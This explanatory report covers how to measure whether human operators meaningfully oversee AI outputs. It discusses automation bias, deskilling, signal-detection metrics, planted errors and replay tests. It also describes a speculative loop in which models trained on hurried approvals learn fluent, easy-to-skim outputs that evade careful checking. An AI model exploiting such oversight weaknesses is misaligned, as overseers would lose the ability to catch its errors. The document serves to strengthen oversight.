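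Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
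| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary, because the Polish doctors had alternated between days with and without AI, while these doctors had stopped using it.

That explanation fits a change in habit, but the trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows for a drop to about 23%. The inexperienced doctors had also gained more than a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss. In the other direction, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI in early training improved trainees' later examinations,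 though the study covered only six doctors and used past records.

### The cost of practice without AI

Practice is a reasonable precaution when operators will need a skill that may fade, even if research hasn't settled whether it does. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling work or simulation with the AI off, and measuring performance separately with and without it. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator practice where that isn't possible. A simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Neither can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so training should also teach general ways of solving problems.

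Live practice can harm the people whose cases are used for it. In the Polish centres, doctors found adenomas in about three more patients per hundred when the AI was on, so withholding it for practice might delay treatment for some patients. If the doctor searched first and then turned on the AI, they would still get much of the practice and keep the second check, but the examination would take longer.

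A plant can use old alarms instead. Two ten-minute cases a week would take each operator about 17 hours a year. That time is worth spending if operators must diagnose pumps when the model is unavailable, or need the same knowledge to catch its errors. If the plant can safely and cheaply shut down a pump until an engineer arrives, the shift operator may not need to know how to diagnose it.

### Permission to disagree

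An operator who can see that the model is wrong may still approve its output to avoid trouble. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist, says in reactions published by Science Media Centre Spain that a person who overrules an AI and turns out to be wrong has to defend the decision, so agreeing can seem less risky. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the consultant Dan Leiva argues that operators need the authority to stop a process without a penalty. Both are opinions, but they fit the finding by Bernstein and colleagues that radiologists followed wrong AI results more often when they believed the results would stay on file.

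Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that making people feel accountable for their own decisions can reduce automation bias. This could backfire if operators have to explain only their rejections, because approving would then be easier. To avoid this, a plant could also ask for a short reason for a random sample of approvals.

Mitchell and colleagues propose separating roles so that nobody oversees an output whose approval benefits them. For example, a production manager with a production target has a reason to dismiss a warning that would stop pump 3. Giving the decision to someone else takes staff time and may delay the response, and a small night shift may have nobody suitable. Separating roles is worthwhile for expensive or irreversible decisions with a real conflict of interest. For routine decisions, removing the production target from the operator's own performance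 assessment takes less staff time. If a separate reviewer can't stop the pump or fears the production manager, the review delays the response without making it safer.

### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues make the broader claim that, with agents, "oversight degrades the overseer." They argue that extended use of AI weakens the attention, critical thinking and expertise that people need to supervise it, and that current agents make this worse by giving supervisors a stream of actions to approve. They want developers to design for these human limits as seriously as for the agent's abilities, and employers to provide training, breaks and rotation.

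The paper reviews other research and contains no new experiment. Its descriptions of automation bias, fading vigilance and approval fatigue are well supported. It also cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These findings show that people oversee agents badly, but not that overseeing agents made them worse at it. Showing that would require measuring how often the same people catch errors over months and comparing them with people doing other work. Evidence that people show less brain connectivity when they write essays with a language model is even less directly related to the claim.

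The paper's most speculative idea is a feedback loop. Tired people approve outputs that are fluent and easy to skim, developers treat the approvals as a sign of success, and training then produces more such outputs, which people judge even less carefully. Each step is plausible, since developers do train models on human feedback, but Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and don't demonstrate all of it in a working product. Checking approvals against outcomes before training, as with rejected warnings, would guard against it.

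Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, with mixed success:

One objection is that people will learn to judge agents as they learned to judge search results. The paper replies that a search engine returns pages to read, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. This makes agents harder to supervise, but people may still be able to learn to do it. The paper adds that agents' abilities are growing too fast for people to keep up, but this is a prediction rather than a finding. The Norwegian trial gives some reason to think that any harm may be reversible, though it involved a different kind of work.

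The paper partly agrees with the objection that better tools will be enough, and its reply is the strongest of the three. Explanations help only if people have the attention and knowledge to use them, and a better interface can't fix an excessive workload or a lack of authority. However, some tools reduce the need for human judgement instead of supporting it. Anthropic's automatic check, for example, caught far more dangerous commands than people did. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automatic checks, but only for properties that don't require judgement, and which properties those are may change as the checks improve.

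AI systems may still need oversight even if alignment improves. Alignment means making a system reliably pursue what people intend. The paper is right that nobody has demonstrated the advances needed to make oversight unnecessary. It also says that rules require oversight now, but requiring companies to provide oversight doesn't show that it works, and the EU's high-risk duties don't apply yet. The paper also argues that an agent serving people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail however good it is. Even an agent that follows its instructions perfectly can go wrong when it lacks information that only the operator has. If better alignment makes such mistakes rare, operators will also have less practice at catching them.

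## Testing whether the operator's influence is real

The override rate is weak evidence of operators' influence, though it is usually the first a plant has because the software logs every click. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and the operator overrides 120 outputs, 60 of them wrong. If overriding a wrong output always fixes it and overriding a right one always breaks it, 40 of the original errors remain and the operator has added 60 new ones. The total is 100 errors, the same as without the operator.

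This operator isn't careless. They have a catch rate of 60% and a false-override rate of 60 out of 900, or 6.7%. The false overrides cancel the benefit because right outputs outnumber wrong ones by nine to one. Other operators could also override 120 outputs, with very different results:

| Wrong outputs overridden | Right outputs overridden | Catch rate | False-override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
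| 95 | 25 | 95% | 2.8% | 30 |
| 60 | 60 | 60% | 6.7% | 100 |
| 12 | 108 | 12% | 12% | 196 |

The operator in the last row does no better than someone choosing at random. A manager who sees only the 12% override rate can't tell these operators apart.

The assumption that an override fixes a wrong output is also optimistic when there are more than two possible answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which people saw a model's suggestions on questions where its confidence was low. They adopted the suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% when it was wrong. When they rejected a wrong suggestion, they found the right answer only 28.9% of the time. At that rate, the pump operator would fix about 17 of the 60 wrong outputs they overrode, leaving 143 errors.

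### Sensitivity and caution

One operator can have a higher catch rate than another because they are better at recognising errors or because they are more willing to object. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates these explanations. It assumes that every output looks more or less suspicious to the operator, and that the operator overrides any output that exceeds some threshold of suspicion. Wrong outputs are assumed to look more suspicious on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap.

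Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who supervise AI. They distinguish sensitivity, which is how well someone can detect errors, from response bias, which is how readily they report one given the same evidence. The usual measure of sensitivity is d-prime, the distance between the two groups of outputs in standard deviations:

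*d*′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-override rate).

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so *z*(50%) is 0. For the operator with 120 overrides, *z*(60%) is 0.25 and *z*(6.7%) is −1.50, which gives a *d*′ of about 1.75. The operator who chooses at random has a *d*′ of 0. The adoption rates in the experiment on low-confidence questions imply a *d*′ of only about 0.46.

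The threshold has its own measure, the criterion *c*, which is minus half the sum of the same two *z* values. Here it is 0.62, and a positive value means that the operator is reluctant to override. If the operator changes only the threshold, *d*′ stays at 1.75 but the results change:

| Overrides per 1,000 outputs | Catch rate | False-override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35% | 1.7% | 80 |
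| 120 | 60% | 6.7% | 100 |
| 200 | 75% | 13.9% | 150 |

If missed errors and false overrides are equally harmful, this operator should override less than half as often. If a missed error is ten times as harmful as a false override, they should override far more, catching about 83% of the errors and rejecting 21% of the correct outputs. These figures are approximate because they assume that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for correct and incorrect outputs.

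Knowing whether sensitivity or the threshold is at fault helps the designer choose a remedy. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) attributes poor detection to badly designed interfaces, too little time, and shortcomings in attention, motivation or training. An operator with low sensitivity therefore needs better evidence, more time or more practice. An operator with good sensitivity but the wrong threshold may only need to know the consequences of each kind of mistake, or to hear from their manager that they won't be punished for stopping a healthy pump.

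Unfair outputs are harder to score than wrong diagnoses because, as Langer and colleagues point out, the tester must first choose a standard of fairness. If a hiring model rejects a qualified applicant from a group that it rejects unusually often, one standard may count the rejection as an error while another does not. The operator's catch rate then depends partly on the tester's choice of standard.

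Measuring accuracy alone can miss a change in an operator's decision threshold. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, some received recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, and some received tools for exploring the evidence without a recommendation. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. However, people who received recommendations needed less evidence to decide that a theme was present, with a threshold (criterion) 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people who worked alone. The tools did not significantly change the threshold. People who knew more about the subject were better at detecting themes, but their thresholds were no different.

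Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias. The baseline criterion was 1.16, which is very cautious, and the recommendations moved people closer to neutral, so the shift isn't necessarily harmful. But in their example of forensic analysts identifying suspects, a lower threshold would mean more false accusations, and a test of accuracy would not have revealed the shift.

A test needs correct outputs as well as wrong ones. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied language models that check other models' recommendations. Detection of wrong recommendations stayed above 99% across the five models. But as the account of the work that came with each recommendation became more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model rejected rose from 58% to 96%. A tester who had used only wrong recommendations would have given that model a nearly perfect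 score, though this result is not evidence about people.

### A test procedure

A plant could test its pump interface as follows:

1. Collect past cases with a known outcome, such as an inspection report, and divide them at random into two sets.
2. Have operators decide one set without the model and the other with it, using the real interface and the real time limits. Swap the sets for half of the operators, so that a difference in difficulty can't look like an effect of the model.
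3. Compare three error rates: the operators alone, the model alone, and both together.
4. Plant known errors among the model's outputs to measure the catch rate, and include enough right outputs to measure the false-override rate.
5. Replay the cases in which operators intervened, with their input removed, to find out what it changed.
6. Record the time per case and ask operators to rate their workload.
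7. Repeat the test after several weeks of normal use, and again after a major change to the model.

The third step needs all three figures. Suppose the operators make 150 errors per 1,000 cases alone, the model makes 100, and the two together also make 100. A vendor could truthfully claim that the model cuts the operators' errors by a third, but the plant would be paying for reviews that don't lower the model's error rate. At two minutes each, 1,000 reviews take 33 hours. The reviews may still be worth the time if the operators catch the expensive errors and add only cheap ones, so the plant should also compare the total cost of the errors, using the same costs as in its rule for when to ask.

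A single session can't show how people will behave once they are used to the system. Benk and Miller found that in the two groups that received a recommendation, with or without an explanation, people required less evidence in the last ten of 20 trials than in the first ten. Weeks of mostly correct warnings could change how much evidence an operator requires by much more, or teach them where the model is weak.

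A plant that cannot run such a test can at least say so. *READY or Not* (2026), which is about deploying agents in companies, treats the success rate of human review as either a measured quantity or an explicit assumption. If a safety case relies on operators catching 80% of the model's errors and nobody has measured this, the safety case should describe the 80% as an assumption.

### Planting errors

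Waiting for real errors takes too long. At one wrong pump warning about every five months, operators would need about 38 years to see 92 of them. The number 92 comes from the usual formula for estimating a proportion *p* to within a margin *m* at 95% confidence:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*².

Estimating a catch rate near 60% with a margin of 10 percentage points requires 3.84 × 0.24 / 0.01, or about 92, planted errors. A margin of 5 points requires about 369. Estimating a false-override rate near 6.7% with a margin of 2 points requires about 600 correct outputs in the planted set.

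The formula treats every answer as independent, but answers from the same person tend to be similar. If a tenth of the variation in answers comes from differences between operators, ten operators with nine planted errors each aren't enough, and the plant needs about 19 operators. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the catch rate from 60% with one display to 70% with another, the plant needs about 350 planted errors per display, whereas the study of agent traces by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 24.

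The planted errors should resemble the model's own. For pump 3, they could include bearing wear diagnosed from a loose sensor, fouling that the model has overlooked, and a repair date calculated from the wrong pump's load. They should also be silent, meaning that no automatic check flags them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code contained a defect that failed the automatic checks, and some contained one that passed them. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining confident. A test with only visible failures would have measured how well people notice a failed check.

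*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) usefully describes how to prepare planted errors. Twelve experts scored teaching videos, first alone and then with scores and comments from an AI judge. The researchers replaced up to three of the AI's scores per video with ones at least two points away on a five-point scale. They told the experts to verify the AI's scores because it could be wrong, but did not mention the planted errors. They excluded 8 of the 34 planted scores because the experts' own consensus was unclear or because recognising the error required knowledge from outside the video.

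The experts rated how much they agreed with each AI score. Given one planted score and one ordinary correct score, these ratings would rank the planted one as less acceptable 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Dong and colleagues separately measured whether experts moved their own scores towards the planted one, because someone can doubt an output and still follow it. The plant should likewise record both whether an operator questions a warning and what they do about it.

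Excluding unclear cases makes the scoring fair but also makes the test easier. Some of the model's real errors will be impossible to recognise from the screen, so operators probably catch a larger share of planted errors than of real ones. Frequent errors also make a test unrealistic, because operators who see a wrong warning in every third case will look harder than those who see one every five months. The plant could instead spread the planted errors over normal shifts. If ten operators each got one a week, collecting 92 would take a little over nine weeks.

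Planting errors in live work can cause harm, and it involves some deception:

- An operator who accepts a planted warning could shut down a healthy pump. The software must intercept the decision before it reaches the equipment and reveal the test immediately afterwards, and it should plant nothing during a disturbance.
- Operators may start to dismiss real warnings as tests, or assume that somebody else will catch a real error. Bainbridge's warning about deliberately making a computer fail applies here, so planted errors should be rare.
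- People may feel tricked. The plant can tell operators in advance that it plants errors and why, without telling them when, and agree the rules with their representatives.
- A developer could mistake the planted outputs for real ones and train on them, so the log has to mark them.

If planting faults during live operation is too risky, the plant can use a simulator or old cases, though people who know they are being tested will probably be more careful. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which discusses people who review the work of software-building models, says that regular exposure to planted faults gives reviewers useful practice in checking. The paper recommends measuring the catch rate over time, and periodically without the model's help, to find out whether reviewers could still do the task themselves.

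### Tests and checklists

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking compliance with Article 14 of the EU AI Act. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that the operator has had training and that a stop button exists. This takes few resources, but it may lead the auditor to assume, without evidence, that oversight works. An empirical test provides that evidence by having operators supervise the system and counting the errors they detect. However, the test requires specialists, its results may not apply to other workplaces, and it is unclear how often to repeat it. The paper suggests combining the two methods, for example by running a test when the checklist gives an unclear answer.

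For the pump interface, reviewing 92 planted errors and 600 right outputs at two minutes each would take the operators 23 hours in total. Preparing realistic errors and establishing the right answers will probably take longer. A vendor that sells the same interface to many plants could prepare the cases once and let each plant run them with its own operators. This would partly address the concern of Langer, Lazar and Baum that small businesses will find compliance especially difficult.

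### Replaying cases without the operator's input

Planted errors show whether operators object when they should, but not whether their objections have any effect. The plant can test this by running the same case again without the operator's input. If the failure probability for pump 3 is 35% with the sensor excluded and 80% with it included, the operator's correction changed the result, whereas 80% both times means it had no effect. Comparing both results with the inspection report shows whether a change was an improvement.

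*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing, that replay can help to check. Tracking requires that the system's behaviour responds to people's reasons. Tracing requires that somebody can trace that behaviour to a person who understood it and could influence it. If removing an operator's input never changes anything, the operator had no influence and does not satisfy the tracing condition, even if their name appears beside every decision.

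Replay is harder with agents because the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) addresses this with a placebo. The software restores a simulated online shop to its exact state before a chosen step, replaces the agent's action with a correction, and runs five continuations. For the placebo, it restores the same state, repeats the agent's original action, and runs five more. The correction is credited with the difference between the two success rates. If the pump agent completes its task in four of five runs after an operator's correction and in two of five without it, the operator gets credit for 40 percentage points, not 80.

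In the researchers' live test, a supervisor could replace one action before it took effect, without knowing whether the run would otherwise fail. They included runs that were going to succeed and applied a small penalty for every intervention, so needless ones lowered the score. One model was among the best at diagnosing failures afterwards but the weakest at preventing them live. All the supervisors were models, so people may perform differently, but the result is still a reason to test operators on live decisions as well as on finished cases.

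Replay requires the original inputs and the same version of the model, and it covers only the part of the process that software can reproduce. If the operator stopped pump 3 and a crew replaced the bearing, replay can show that the model would have left the pump running, but not whether the pump would have failed. Replay also gives the same result for careful and careless approvals, since neither changes the output, so telling them apart requires planted errors.

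### The evidence from experiments

The three-way comparison has a large literature. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and both together. The analysis expresses the differences as Hedges' *g*, and a positive value means that people with AI did better:

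| Comparison | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

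The pattern of losses and gains that Wilson and colleagues cite comes from these figures. One of the included papers tested different tasks using the same design and an equally accurate AI. At detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to rely on the AI. This fits the formula for combined errors, since a person who knows little about a task will tend to catch few of the AI's errors and replace many of its right answers with wrong ones.

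Human-AI combinations performed worse on decision tasks, which made up about 85% of the results. Their gain on content-creation tasks could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Showing an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

In October 2026, the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update that covers only generative AI. They used AI agents to find the studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task. Unlike in the earlier analysis, explanations were associated with a larger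 improvement over people working alone. These last two findings are exploratory, because the experiments that divided the work or used explanations may also have differed in other ways. The agents may also have made mistakes, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

Only 171 of the 1,955 results included how the AI performed without people. The others can show that AI helps people, but not whether people improve on the AI alone, which is what plant managers need to find out about their operators.

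The averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace because results varied enormously between experiments, and an interface could plausibly do much better or worse. Experiments that give the person and the model the same information also leave out whatever only the operator would know. Most experiments used a single measure of performance, whereas a plant may keep operators mainly to prevent a few very expensive failures. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that laboratory set-ups may not represent practical use. The newer analysis adds that the results don't cover long-term effects on skill. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the findings apply better to an accept-or-reject screen than to one where the operator corrects a step inside the model's computation.

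Even with these limits, the averages put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that adding an operator makes a more accurate model safer. The way to meet that burden is the plant's own three-way comparison.

### Monitoring reviewers in everyday use

Between tests, the plant can watch for signs that reviewing has changed. Each sign has an innocent explanation as well as a worrying one:

| Signal | It may show that | It may also mean that |
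|---|---|---|
| Review time falls | Operators have stopped reading the evidence | They have learned to read the display faster |
| Operators disagree with the model less often | They defer to it | The model has improved |
| Operators open the sensor curves less often | They no longer check | The main screen now shows what they need |
| Most rejections have the same reason | They click the first option | One faulty sensor causes most of the wrong warnings |

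Review time is most useful for detecting approvals that were too fast. If reading the evidence takes at least 40 seconds and half of the approvals take five seconds, operators can't have read it in those cases. A long review time is weaker evidence that the operator did read it, because they may have been doing something else.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends comparing the override rate with the model's measured error rate, and says that an operator who never overrides a fallible machine isn't reviewing. This claim is too strict when errors are rare. If 1% of warnings are wrong, there is a 37% chance that 100 warnings contain no errors, so an operator who approved them all may have been right every time. The chance of no errors falls below 5% only after about 300 warnings, which would take 15 months to collect at 20 a month.

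A log with many recorded actions doesn't prove that the operator checked effectively either. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who missed silent defects had often run checks, but these were too generic to reveal the defect. Some found evidence of the defect and misread it. Requests for evidence are therefore more informative if the log shows which evidence the operator opened. For example, the vibration curve and the sensor's installation date can expose a loose sensor, but the pump's manual can't.

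*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking rejection rates, reasons and review times, but notes that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean oversight is good. It also recommends that organisations review individual cases. An experienced engineer could read ten approvals and ten rejections each month and judge whether the evidence on the screen supported them. This would take a few hours and could reveal problems that the counts would miss, such as operators rejecting correct warnings because the spare part is never in stock.

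### Surveillance and targets

If managers reward or punish people for a measurement, they will change it. If the plant requires a review time of at least 60 seconds, operators can leave the window open while they do something else. A quota for overrides is worse because it can increase the number of errors. If the operator with a *d*′ of 1.75 had to override 200 outputs instead of 120, they would catch more of the model's errors but make so many correct outputs wrong that the remaining errors would rise from 100 to 150. The plant should therefore set no targets for time or overrides, and judge the review process by its catch rate, its false-override rate and the cost of the remaining errors.

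More detailed monitoring also intrudes on people. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded participants' gaze, heart activity, cursor movements and keystrokes, which may be acceptable in a study that people have volunteered for. At work, the same monitoring would continue through every shift, and the data would still be hard to interpret, since a person who has stopped moving the mouse may be thinking. A plant can get most of the information it needs from the decision log it already keeps for investigating incidents.

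Individual scores are unreliable as well as intrusive. An operator with a true catch rate of 60% who is shown nine planted errors could easily catch as few as three or as many as eight by chance. Ranking staff by such scores would mostly reward luck and give operators a reason to reject anything that looked like a test. The plant can combine results across a shift team and restrict access to individual records, though in a team of three, everyone may still guess individual results.

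The signals are most useful for deciding when to run another test. Suppose typical review time falls from 90 seconds to 30 over two months, and overrides drop by half. The plant could insert deliberate errors again over the following weeks. If the catch rate is still near 60%, operators have probably learned to read the display faster, and nothing needs to change. If it has fallen to 30%, the plant should first look at the number of requests, the time available and any recent changes to the screen, because a decline across a whole team is unlikely to be one person's fault.
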